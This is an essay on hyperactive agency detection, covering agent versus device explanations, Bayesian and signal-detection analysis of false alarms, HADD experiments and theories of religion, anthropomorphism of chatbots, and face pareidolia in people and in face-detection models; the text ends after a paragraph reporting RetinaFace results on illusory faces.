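# Hyperactive agency detection and the risks of biasing AI toward agent explanations

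## What it means to explain something by an agent

Agency detection is judging from cues that an agent is present or was at work. People do this all the time and are sometimes wrong, as when they mistake a creaking floor for an intruder. The hypothesis of hyperactive agency detection (HADD) holds that people have an evolved detector that even slight evidence of an agent can trigger. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed giving AI a similar bias so that it can find the people it should serve. Whether that is wise depends partly on what an agent is and how anyone can tell that one was there.

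Suppose that overnight, two empty plastic pots in a garden rolled against the fence, and a sack of birdseed that stood by the shed ended up on the lawn with its side torn open. Perhaps a fox looking for food smelled the seed and dragged the sack out to get at it. Or perhaps it was the wind. Gusts push light objects along until something stops them, and a sack that blows over can tear on a nail.

The fox story is an agent explanation, a hypothesis that accounts for the data by the goals and beliefs of some agent. An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by goals it pursues in light of information it has. The fox's goal (food) and information (the smell) explain what happened to the sack. The wind story is a device explanation, which accounts for the same data by a fixed mechanism or input-output rule, with no goals. These terms follow Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and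 Devices* describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises. In one of the paper's examples, someone who supposes that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it travels in a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics gives the curve directly.

### The intentional stance

The idea behind agent explanations comes largely from *True Believers* (1981), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett compared this with the physical stance, which bases predictions on physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance. Under the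 design stance, the predictor ignores the physics and assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside.

The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time. It also works on foxes and chess computers, and Dennett extended it to clams and even to lightning, which an electrician once described to him as always wanting the best way to ground. Dennett himself raised the objection that a lectern can also be described as a rational agent, one that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett answered that it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

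Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule, the "unity condition", under which talk of goals is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That stimulus and response fully account for the behaviour, so a goal would explain nothing more. The fox, by contrast, tears a sack on Monday, tips over a bin on Tuesday and digs under the hen house on Wednesday. These acts share no single smell or movement, but each is a way of getting food. The goal also lets us predict, as no list of triggers would, that the fox will try something else if the gardener locks up the hens.

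### The thermostat, and whether agency is a fact

A thermostat is a hard case because both kinds of explanation fit it about equally well. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" because "start heating when the temperature falls below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, shows how easily the explanation can leave out the goal. Saying that the thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 accounts for all the behaviour covered by saying that it does what it can to keep the room near 68.

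Dennett conceded much of this. A thermostat has no concept of heat, and with a different sensor and output the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But he saw no "magic moment" at which a machine starts really having beliefs. As a thermostat gains the ability to recognize shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, it gradually becomes a machine that could do hardly any job except heat rooms.

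The difference between the thermostat and the fox is clearer when their surroundings change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The colder the room gets, the more the thermostat cools it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as something that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The thermostat alone doesn't meet this definition, but the thermostat together with its designers does, because designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built it another way.

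So whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary, and some researchers conclude that agency always depends on choices like this. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement of agency presupposes choices that the system itself does not settle: where the system ends, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. Their argument about goals is the most troubling, because one can find a goal that fits any system with outputs. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as aiming at 20 degrees.

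Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They argue that a system can be an agent only if its own past activity changes the rules by which it transforms its inputs, and that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. A thermostat doesn't meet it, though how far short it falls is less clear, because the paper puts on/off thermostats in the lowest of its three classes and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in the middle one. A chess program whose code never changes would presumably fail the condition too, even though the intentional stance works very well for predicting such programs.

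Dennett's own position lies between these. In *True Believers*, he treats the stance as more than a convenience, though readers often take it to be only that; the survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes it as a strategy "without any metaphysical implication". Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone, with no notion of what the broker wants. He argues that they would still miss something real, because countless different movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what those movements have in common. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter. List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further towards realism and treats the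 stance's success as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but does not constitute that ability.

The dispute matters less for detection than it might seem, because a fox either was in the garden or was not, whether or not a thermostat counts as an agent. For a borderline system, "there was no agent here" has to mean that attributing goals and beliefs to it predicts its behaviour no better than a plain rule does, which one can check. However, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post by jbkjr, that an agent explanation's success so far does not by itself show why it should keep predicting well in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Shah argued that showing this requires something more, such as knowledge of how the system works inside.

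### Weighing the fox against the wind

Bayesian inference gives a standard way to compare two explanations. It starts with a prior, the probability a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Suppose that in this garden, on mornings when things have moved, the wind has been responsible four times as often as an animal. The prior probability of an animal is then 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. (The numbers here are invented, and the example assumes that no third explanation is in play.)

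Next comes the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Say that an animal, when one comes, tears open the seed sack on 60% of its visits, while a wind strong enough to move things leaves the sack torn only 5% of the time. The ratio is 60 to 5, or 12. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

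One quarter times 12 is 3, so after seeing the torn sack the gardener should put the odds of an animal at 3 to 1, or 75%. A further clue, such as a paw print, multiplies the odds again by its own ratio, provided the clues are independent under each explanation.

An intact sack would have been evidence for the wind. Animals leave the sack intact on 40% of visits and the wind leaves it intact on 95% of windy nights, so the ratio is about 0.42 and the probability of an animal drops to just under 10%. A second gardener who reads the evidence the same way but starts at even odds, as if animals and wind were equally common causes, would put the probability of an animal at 92% for the torn sack and 30% for the intact one. In the intact case, with only two displaced pots to go on, this gardener thinks an animal is three times as likely as the garden's record supports. The second gardener has an agent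 bias, which is a feature of a learner that makes it prefer agent explanations more than the evidence and the true base rates warrant. This bias does the most damage when evidence is weak, because strong evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior.

A bias can also get in through the likelihoods. "An animal did it" is a loose hypothesis, and after the fact one can nearly always think of a goal that would have made an animal do exactly this. The likelihood should be an average over all the goals an animal might have had, weighted by how common they are, and most of those goals would have left the garden looking different. Dennett's lectern is an extreme case. A desire to stay put would make its stillness certain, but so does ordinary physics, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the stillness is no evidence of a mind, however common lecterns with desires are.

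A gardener who has to turn a probability into a verdict of "animal" or "no animal" can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm reports an agent where there is none, and a miss fails to report one that is there. If animals are responsible on twenty of a hundred such mornings, always saying "animal" produces eighty false alarms and no misses, while always saying "no animal" produces twenty misses and no false alarms. A gardener with accurate probabilities might still prefer false alarms to misses if a fox among the hens would be much worse than a needless night in the cold with a torch. That preference reflects the consequences of each error and need not distort the gardener's beliefs.

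Beliefs are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the stated thing is true. Of all the mornings on which the gardener says 75%, an animal should be responsible on about three in four. Calibration alone does not make a good detector. Someone who ignored the sack and said 20% every morning would be perfectly calibrated in this garden but would not help anyone tell which mornings an animal was responsible.

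### Finding people, and three ways to get it wrong

Alignment researchers care about this because an AI meant to serve people must first identify them in its data and then infer what they want. Both steps are hard to specify. *can few shot learning teach ai right from wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that plans to teach a machine human values by example still lack a clear definition of "human". The main tool for the second step is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. It usually assumes that there is an agent to study, so something else has to establish that first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI should follow normative standards suited to its role instead of its users' preferences, but even such a system would have to know which things around it are people.

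People and AIs can make three different errors about agents. One is to see an agent where there is none. A gardener might blame a fox for wind damage and buy a fence. An AI might attribute wishes to a thermostat or a stock index and try to satisfy them.

Another error is to settle on the wrong agent. Suppose an animal did come, but it was the neighbour's dog and not a fox. This is both a miss and a false alarm, since the dog goes undetected and the fox is wrongly blamed. A household assistant that mistook a visiting electrician for its owner would make the same error, inferring the electrician's goals competently but serving the wrong person. A general preference for agent explanations over device explanations does not prevent this, because the fox and the dog are both agents and the preference favours them equally.

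The learner may also find the right agent but attribute the wrong goals to it. The gardener correctly blames the fox but decides that it wanted sacking to line its den, and so locks away the empty sacks and leaves the seed in an open tub. Such mistakes are hard to rule out because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. An observer who assumed the map was right would conclude that the drone meant to block the road. Levine notes that without further assumptions, no amount of behaviour can reveal an agent's goals, even in principle, because the same actions fit many combinations of goals and beliefs.

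## How people detect agents, and whether they over-detect

People can often tell from movement alone that an agent is present. One cue is self-started motion. A pebble that starts moving across a table with nothing touching it looks alive. Another cue is pursuit, in which one thing keeps correcting its course to close in on another. A third is response at a distance, as when pigeons scatter before a dog reaches them. Agents also tend to move efficiently towards a goal. A beetle that walks around a stone to reach a leaf, but takes the straight path once the stone is gone, behaves as though it wants to get to the leaf.

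Sensitivity to such cues appears early in life and in other species. *Perception of animate motion in dogs*, a 2025 review, describes experiments that showed dogs, human adults and five-month-old infants two displays side by side, one with a shape chasing another and one with shapes moving independently. All three groups soon turned their attention to the independent shapes. The proposed explanation is that they recognised the chase quickly and moved on to the display that made less sense, though looking times can't show how a dog or an infant understands a chase. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, cites work on a kind of irregular path that looks animate to people and prompts medaka fish to hunt.

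Evidence that people over-detect agents has to come from cases where no agent is present. Someone who correctly reports a chase has made no mistake, so the evidence above does not show that people see too many agents.

### Heider and Simmel's triangles

The best-known possible example of over-detection involves a film of about two and a half minutes that Heider and Simmel (1944) described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and photographed them on a glass plate, moving them slightly between exposures. In the film, the shapes move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door.

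Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people, though two described birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the men fight, and the couple escape while the first man smashes up his own house.

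A second group of 36 women was told to interpret the movements as the actions of people. Their answers show how closely viewers agree when they interpret the movements this way, but are not evidence that people do so unprompted. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. Thirty-three thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

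Heider and Simmel traced many of these judgements to particular movements. The large triangle seemed to win the fight because it hit the small one more often and drove it backwards until it stood motionless against a wall. The small triangle and the disc seemed to belong together because they appeared and left together and often moved together. When 44 other women watched the film in reverse, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner and an executioner, and another was about parents arguing over a child.

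Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) argue in *Belief as explanation* that this is not over-detection. Heider and Simmel made their film to imitate the movements of agents, and only living things and imitations of them move that way. Later experimenters found that viewers struggled to see agents, or to make sense of the film at all, when even one of the agent-like cues was missing. Heider and Simmel's viewers also did not think that cardboard could fall in love. Willard and Russell-Wilks suggest that they were describing the scene they thought the experimenters wanted to portray. If so, the viewers were right that an agent was at work, because two psychologists had moved the shapes.

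### False reports of a chase

Chasing displays allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter decides whether a chase takes place. Several discs move around a screen, and one disc, the "wolf", follows another, the "sheep", on only some trials. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) varied how far the wolf could stray from heading straight at the sheep, which they called chasing subtlety. Viewers found a chase harder to detect as the wolf strayed further.

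Shapes can seem to chase something because of the direction they point, even when no chase is happening. Bownds (2010), in *wolfpack effect*, reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which dart-like shapes moved at random but always pointed towards a disc. They seemed to hunt it as a pack. This impression made viewers worse at detecting real pursuit, and when viewers steered the disc themselves, they avoided the shapes that pointed at it. This is closer to a false alarm than anything in Heider and Simmel's film, since the movements had no connection with the disc, but the experimenters had supplied a cue that normally indicates interest. Kawabe found that a different cue to direction, eyes placed on a shape, made the shape look more alive but did not help viewers detect a chase.

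Some people make these mistakes more often than others. In *Paranoid and Teleological Thinking give rise to distinct Social Hallucinations in Vision*, Castiello, Ongchoco and colleagues (2024) gave online participants the wolf-and-sheep task and questionnaires on paranoia (the belief that others intend harm) and teleological thinking (the tendency to find a purpose in events). Participants who scored higher on either trait were more likely to report a chase when there was none. According to a news report on the research (Dolan, 2025), there were 623 participants, who did not come from a clinical population.

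In later experiments, Castiello and colleagues asked participants to pick out the wolf and the sheep and rate their confidence. High scorers were worse at identifying them, and when there was no chase they were more confident in their wrong choices. The researchers call these confident errors "social hallucinations". An exploratory analysis linked paranoia mainly to mistakes about the sheep and teleological thinking mainly to mistakes about the wolf.

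Castiello concludes that the problem is in perception, not reasoning. Young (2025) points out in *Could paranoia be a visual issue?* that the data don't settle this, because faulty vision might distort people's beliefs or their beliefs might change what they see. A later preprint, *Exaggerated Volatility Beliefs Drive Social Hallucinations in Paranoia*, points to a cause that isn't specific to agents. Its participants also did a learning task in which the best choice sometimes changed without warning. Highly paranoid participants were quicker to abandon a choice that had just paid off, as though they expected the rules to change at any moment, and this unusual learning predicted how many confident false reports of chasing they made. So someone can see far too many agents and may still have no fault in any mechanism dedicated to detecting them.

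### From a rustle to a spirit

HADD is a claim about people in general, proposed to explain religion. In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that religious belief is a by-product of a tendency to mistake other things for humans. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2017) reviews this theory and its successors. According to Guthrie, everything people perceive is ambiguous, so they bet on whatever would matter most if it were there, such as a burglar rather than the wind. They therefore try a human model before any other. Because humans can cause so many things, the model often fits even when no human was involved.

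The psychologist Justin Barrett widened the idea from humans to all self-propelled, goal-directed creatures, and he named the supposed detector in 2000. He expected it to be most active when people are hunting or feel hunted, whereas Guthrie thought the bias operates more or less all the time.

*Seeking the Supernatural*, by Van Leeuwen and van Elk, describes how a later version of the theory, by Barrett and Jonathan Lanman, explains the path from a cue to a belief. If a curtain moves unexpectedly, the detector responds to this slight evidence because, in evolutionary terms, missing a predator is worse than being startled by a draught. The person feels that someone is there. They then use mentalizing, the capacity to reason about what others think and want, to give the unseen visitor an identity and a motive. They might decide, for example, that a dead grandfather has come back on the anniversary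 of his death. A person who has already heard that the dead visit the living will find this more plausible. The experience then strengthens that belief, which makes the detector more sensitive next time.

The weakest step is from feeling that an agent is present to believing in spirits. People usually check, find nobody and forget about it, and Guthrie himself observed that they often dismiss the faces they see in clouds. Barrett and Lanman accepted part of this objection and proposed that false alarms, beliefs and talk about spirits reinforce one another, rather than false alarms directly causing belief. This is more plausible but harder to test, because it no longer requires that people who detect more agents formed their beliefs as a result.

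Andersen's separate complaint is that neither Barrett nor the anthropologist Scott Atran, who proposed a similar theory, specified how the detector works inside. Without those details, it is hard to predict when the detector should misfire. It is also unclear how it could be sensitive enough to make people see spirits everywhere, yet accurate enough for them to hunt large animals together.

### Looking for the bias

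A person who reports many absent agents might be biased or might just have trouble telling agents from noise. Signal detection theory separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of trials with an agent on which the person reports one, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of trials without an agent on which the person reports one anyway. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive numbers and lower rates become negative ones. Then:

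sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In an invented example, a cautious observer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, while a jumpy one has rates of 80% and 40%. Both have a d′ of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling agents from noise. But c is about +0.29 for the cautious observer, who leans towards "no agent", and −0.29 for the jumpy one, who leans towards "agent". If HADD is right, people should have negative values of c, at least when the evidence is ambiguous and they feel threatened.

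Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this in six experiments with 233 participants, most of them students. In four of them, participants watched moving dots for two seconds and then reported whether they had seen a human figure. On half of the trials, twelve of the dots marked the joints of a person walking. On the other half, the twelve dots moved in the same way but from random positions, so they formed no figure. Another 48, 96 or 192 dots served as distractors.

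In the first experiment, each trial followed either a threatening picture, such as a snake or a gun, or an exciting but pleasant one, such as a skydiver. The 30 participants answered correctly 66.8% of the time. Adding distractors made them less accurate, as intended, but threatening pictures changed neither their accuracy nor their bias. They leaned towards reporting that nobody was there, which is the opposite of the bias HADD implies.

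The other experiments used different pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality. In one, participants tried to detect a human agent in noisy sound, and in another they judged whether geometrical shapes were moving intentionally. Threat did not increase false detections in any of these experiments. In all five experiments where participants judged whether a human was present, they generally leaned towards "absent".

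Some of these results are weak evidence about threat. Participants in the second experiment found snakes and guns no more frightening than the comparison pictures, which included dirty toilets and cockroaches, and the first experiment included no check of whether the pictures had frightened anyone. The general leaning towards "absent" doesn't depend on whether the threats worked, but it does depend on the setting. A response bias reflects what people expect and how bad they think an error would be, as well as what they see, and a student at a screen loses nothing by missing a figure made of dots. The finding shows that people don't report agents on slight evidence in every setting, but it can't show how they would behave alone in a forest at night.

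In the preregistered study *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) had 199 people explore a foggy virtual forest and press a button whenever they perceived a being. The forest contained none, so every press was a false alarm. All participants had the same information about how many beings to expect, but some read that the beings were hostile and others read a neutral description. The results did not confirm that people falsely detect more agents when they expect them to be dangerous.

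If false alarms feed supernatural belief, we might expect believers to make more of them, but the results are inconsistent. In a 2013 study that Andersen summarises, Michiel van Elk gave the walking-figure task to believers in the paranormal and to sceptics. Believers were more likely to detect an agent at low and intermediate levels of noise, but the difference disappeared at high levels, where the evidence was most ambiguous and HADD would lead us to expect the largest gap. Van Elk and colleagues later ran five more experiments and found an effect of religiosity in three. Maij and colleagues found no relation between supernatural beliefs and agent detection.

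Some findings do support HADD. Maij and colleagues cite one study in which threatening pictures led people with high trait anxiety to hear more speech that wasn't there, and another in which people listening to fearful music more often mistook a rope for a snake. Willard and Russell-Wilks therefore overstate their case when they write that HADD has gained "no supportive empirical evidence in almost 30 years". But these studies concern the effects of fear, in one case only on anxious people, and do not show a general bias towards reporting agents, so Willard and Russell-Wilks have the stronger case on that point. Citing Maij and colleagues, they add that people are, if anything, reluctant to report agents from ambiguous cues. They accept that people readily see faces in clouds and toast, but note that the brain corrects this within about a quarter of a second and that seeing a face doesn't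 make people think an object is alive.

HADD still has defenders. Willard and Russell-Wilks describe a 2024 review by Atkinson, who distinguishes using the hypothesis to explain how religion began from using it to explain how existing religious beliefs survive. Atkinson argues that critics have mostly tested HADD as an account of how beliefs survive and have wrongly rejected it as an account of how they began. He thinks both uses are defensible, because over-detection makes evolutionary sense when missing a real agent does more harm than a false alarm.

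Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers knew the difference, and turned to the survival of beliefs only because they had failed to find a general bias and hoped to save part of the theory. They also object that an argument for why a bias would have been useful is not evidence that people have it. Their second objection seems logically right to me, but Atkinson makes a valid point about the experiments.

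Studies of students who grew up surrounded by religious ideas can't show how people came to believe in spirits before such ideas existed. Occasionally mistaking something for an agent might have been enough to start a tradition, without any general bias toward seeing agents. In that case, as Willard and Russell-Wilks observe, researchers need to explain why people occasionally turned such a mistake into belief in a spirit instead of dismissing it.

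### Expectations that supply the agent

Szymanek and van Elk (2024) note that accounts of agency detection differ on whether it depends on threat, ambiguity or prior belief. Andersen's account emphasizes prior belief and applies predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the errors to improve its next prediction. When the senses are unreliable, as in fog or darkness, the brain gives the errors less weight and relies mainly on its prediction. Andersen argues that most false alarms about agents arise this way, when a strong expectation of an agent is combined with poor evidence.

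The combination matters for the same reason that the second gardener's bad prior did most damage when the evidence was weak. Suppose that a walker in fog sees a vague dark shape that is 1.5 times as likely if a person is there as if nobody is. A walker who starts out thinking that there is a 5% chance of meeting someone at that spot should raise it to about 7%. One who starts at 50% should go to 60%, and may well call out a greeting. If the fog then lifts to reveal a tree stump, evidence that is fifty times as likely if nobody is there, the expectant walker's probability falls from 60% to about 3%. (The numbers are again invented.)

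Willard and Russell-Wilks describe an experiment on hearing voices in noise that fits Andersen's account well. Participants showed no general tendency to over-detect voices. Those led to expect many voices reported more that weren't there, while those led to expect few missed more of the real ones. A detector with a fixed bias towards agents would not so easily produce both errors. The virtual forest study also fits, because Szymanek and colleagues varied the threat but not the expected number of beings, and on Andersen's account the expected number should matter.

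Predictive coding is also hard to test, because almost any false alarm can be attributed to a strong expectation after the fact. Researchers can test the account only if they measure or manipulate the expectation beforehand. The account also does not imply that some people rely on expectations more than others in everything they perceive. *No common factor for illusory percepts*, a 2023 test of the theory, found no single factor behind people's susceptibility to different illusions, but it did find a link between seeing illusory patterns and a tendency towards delusions.

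Van Leeuwen and van Elk also start from belief, but emphasise what believers do. They distinguish general beliefs, such as that God exists, from personal ones, such as that God visited me in hospital. People mostly learn general beliefs from their culture. They then seek out settings likely to produce a feeling of presence, such as a dimly lit cathedral with a statue of Mary, because the feeling lets them form personal beliefs about an agent they already believe in. This reverses the order in HADD, where the feeling comes first. Their account does not explain where the culture got its general beliefs, which is why Willard and Russell-Wilks look for the origin elsewhere.

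### Minds as explanations

Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people are biased towards having some explanation rather than none, and that agents are often the explanation that comes to mind most easily. When something important happens, such as a storm or an illness, and people know of no simpler cause, they fall back on the kind of cause they know best, which is a person's thoughts and wishes. They might decide, for example, that the storm came because someone was angry. This also suggests something to do, because an angry being might be appeased. Over generations, people elaborate on what the being likes and dislikes, until the explanation becomes a body of doctrine and ritual.

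Willard and Russell-Wilks's account does not require anyone to mistake a sight or sound for an agent. That is an advantage, because many gods have no bodies and are not thought to hide in bushes. Willard and Russell-Wilks also regard reasoning about such minds as slow and effortful, unlike the automatic response that HADD describes. Their account predicts that agent explanations will become less common as other explanations spread. They cite rainmaking rituals in China, which people abandoned because they had adopted a different view of what causes rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed.

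A mechanical explanation does not always replace an explanation that involves an agent, because people may be using the two to answer different questions. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard reported that when a granary collapsed on some people among the Azande of central Africa, others blamed witchcraft. He pointed out that termites had eaten the supports, which the Azande already knew. Termites explained why the granary fell, but not why it fell at that moment on those particular people.

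The account also has a gap, because a need for explanation does not by itself lead people to think of minds. Willard and Russell-Wilks acknowledge that some traditions explain good and bad fortune by karma, a force with no wishes of its own. To explain why people turn to agents, they draw on the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. On this theory, people attribute human minds to other things partly because human thoughts and desires are so familiar that they come easily to mind. People also do it when they are lonely and when they want to understand and influence something, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Willard and Russell-Wilks think that familiarity and the wish for influence matter most for religion. Maij and colleagues cite experimental evidence that anthropomorphism increases when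 people feel lonely, uncertain or less in control.

### Minds in chatbots

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (2025) offers HADD as one reason people see minds in chatbots. But HADD is meant to explain why people detect agents from faint evidence, such as a rustle in the grass. A chatbot produces pages of relevant, fluent replies of a kind that until recently only people could write, so people don't need an oversensitive detector to see a mind behind them.

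The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a humanlike mind in language that resembles the products of human thought but is not sufficient evidence of such a mind. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding and empathy, which researchers still call the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon faded with ELIZA but lasts with current chatbots. The survey replies that a more durable impression is not necessarily more accurate, since better performance could strengthen the illusion. It also suggests that people may respond this way even when they know they are talking to a computer.

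Whether the user is mistaken depends on what they attribute to the chatbot. Psychologists distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. If goals and information predict the chatbot's behaviour better than any simple rule does, the user is right to treat it as an agent in the sense used here. The claim that it feels lonely when the user logs off is about experience and needs separate evidence.

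People's expectations also affect which kind of mind they see. The survey describes research by Spatola and colleagues, who showed participants examples of people interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs, such as that objects can have spirits, attributed more thought to the robots but no more emotion. Among Western participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more emotion to the robots but no more thought.

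### Where a bias can sit

Three neighbours might each hear a floorboard creaking at night and conclude, for different reasons, that there is a burglar. The first has an oversensitive detector and hears irregular creaks as footsteps. The second hears the creaks accurately but has been listening to rumours about break-ins and greatly overestimates how common they are. The third has no such fears but can't think why a floor would creak with nobody on it.

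In Bayesian terms, the neighbour who hears footsteps has misread the evidence, the one who believes the rumours has a bad prior, and the one who can't think of another cause has left a hypothesis out of the comparison. All three make the same false alarm, so we can't tell them apart by counting false alarms. They also need different help. Accurate burglary figures would reassure the neighbour who believes the rumours, but the one who can't think of another cause needs to learn that floorboards contract as a house cools. Neither would be much help to the neighbour who hears footsteps, who might need practice with recordings of empty houses.

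## Illusory faces in people and in vision models

One way to find the cause of false alarms is to compare them with answers to suitable control images. This method suits pareidolia, which is seeing a meaningful pattern, such as a face, where there is none. For example, many people see a face in an electrical outlet with two slots above a round hole. A photograph of a similar outlet that doesn't look like a face can serve as the control. Someone who reports a face only in the first outlet is probably responding to the arrangement of the slots and hole, while reports of a face in both suggest another cause.

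Wardle, Ewing and colleagues (2023), in *Children perceive illusory faces in objects as male more often than female*, made this comparison with 412 people aged 4 to 80. Participants reported a face in 90% of the photographs with illusory faces, 7% of the photographs of matching objects, and almost all photographs of real human faces. The signal detection formulas applied to the first two rates give a sensitivity d′ of about 2.8 and a response bias c of about +0.1. Participants were therefore very sensitive to the face-like arrangement and had almost no general bias towards answering "face". Because the researchers selected the photographs, these rates do not show how often people see faces in everyday objects.

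Turning a picture upside down is another useful control because it keeps the object and its colours but disrupts the face-like arrangement. In *Face pareidolia in the brain*, this reduced impressions of a face by 25% in women and almost 50% in men.

### The first quarter of a second

People might see these faces because rough visual features quickly trigger a face detector, or because they study an object for a while and decide that two knobs could be eyes. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, compared these explanations by measuring how soon the brain responds. Twenty-two people viewed 32 photographs each of illusory faces, matching objects and human faces during magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Their only task was to judge which way each picture was tilted, so they had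 no reason to look for faces.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell from brain activity which kind of photograph a person was viewing, and tested it on photographs left out of the training. It was best at telling illusory faces from matching objects about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, when its accuracy at telling human faces from objects also first peaked. At that moment, illusory faces produced activity more like that for human faces than the matching objects did. By about 260 milliseconds, activity for illusory faces grouped with activity for ordinary objects.

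The early peak is better explained by fast detection than by slow reinterpretation. In brain scans of people viewing the same photographs, activity in two face-selective regions distinguished illusory faces from matching objects, while activity in an object-selective region and a scene-selective region did not. Wardle and colleagues conclude that a broadly tuned detector makes an error that the brain then quickly resolves. Yet people still see the face long after those 260 milliseconds, so whatever the brain has resolved by then has not removed the experience. *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* (Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues, 2024) later found signals passing in both directions across a large network of brain regions, so a single detector whose error is then corrected is probably too simple an explanation.

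### What people believe about a potato with a face

Someone who sees a face in a potato does not normally conclude that the potato has a mind. *Pareidolia in a Built Environment as a Complex Phenomenological Ambiguous Stimuli* reports a consensus that people who experience pareidolia know that what they see is not real. But they often see much more than eyes and a mouth.

Wardle, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory faces are more likely to be perceived as male than female*, asked people to rate 256 photographs of illusory faces. "Neutral" was the most common answer about emotion for only 19% of the photographs, and three quarters of the faces were mostly rated as under 30. About half of the answers about gender were "neutral", but 81% of the rest were "male".

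The researchers ran controls to test whether people simply say "male" whenever they are unsure. Across all the experiments, 3,815 adults took part. Participants showed no overall leaning towards "male" when they read only the names of the objects or saw matching objects without faces, and they chose "female" slightly more often when they saw blends of male and female human faces. The bias therefore depends on the illusory face itself. Wardle and colleagues suggest that people may treat a face as male unless details such as eyelashes indicate otherwise. "Male" would then still be a default answer, but a minimal face would trigger it rather than general uncertainty. The 2023 study found the same bias in children aged four to eight.

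These participants were describing how the objects looked. An agent explanation would go further and use a potato's anger to explain something that had happened. People can see a potato as looking angry without believing that it is angry, because they know a lot about potatoes. A vision model's label may go straight to another program that lacks this knowledge. If the label is "human", the program may treat the potato as a person.

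### A detector that learned animal faces

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) asked in *Seeing Faces in Things* whether face detectors are subject to the same illusion. They collected five thousand web images with illusory faces, and a single annotator drew a box around each face and recorded what it resembled. The annotator judged only 47% of the faces accidental, so people may have meant many of the objects to look like faces.

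The researchers tested RetinaFace, one of the best detectors of human faces at the time. They scored it by average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most of the faces without drawing many boxes elsewhere. In this test, a box around an outlet's "face" counted as correct, although in ordinary use it would be a false alarm. Two versions of RetinaFace, built on a smaller and a larger network, scored 7.9% and 2.8%. Extra training on human faces raised these scores only to 9.8% and 3.6%. Training on animal faces instead raised them to 16.7% and 15.4%, and training on illusory faces raised them to 33.9% and 27.1%.

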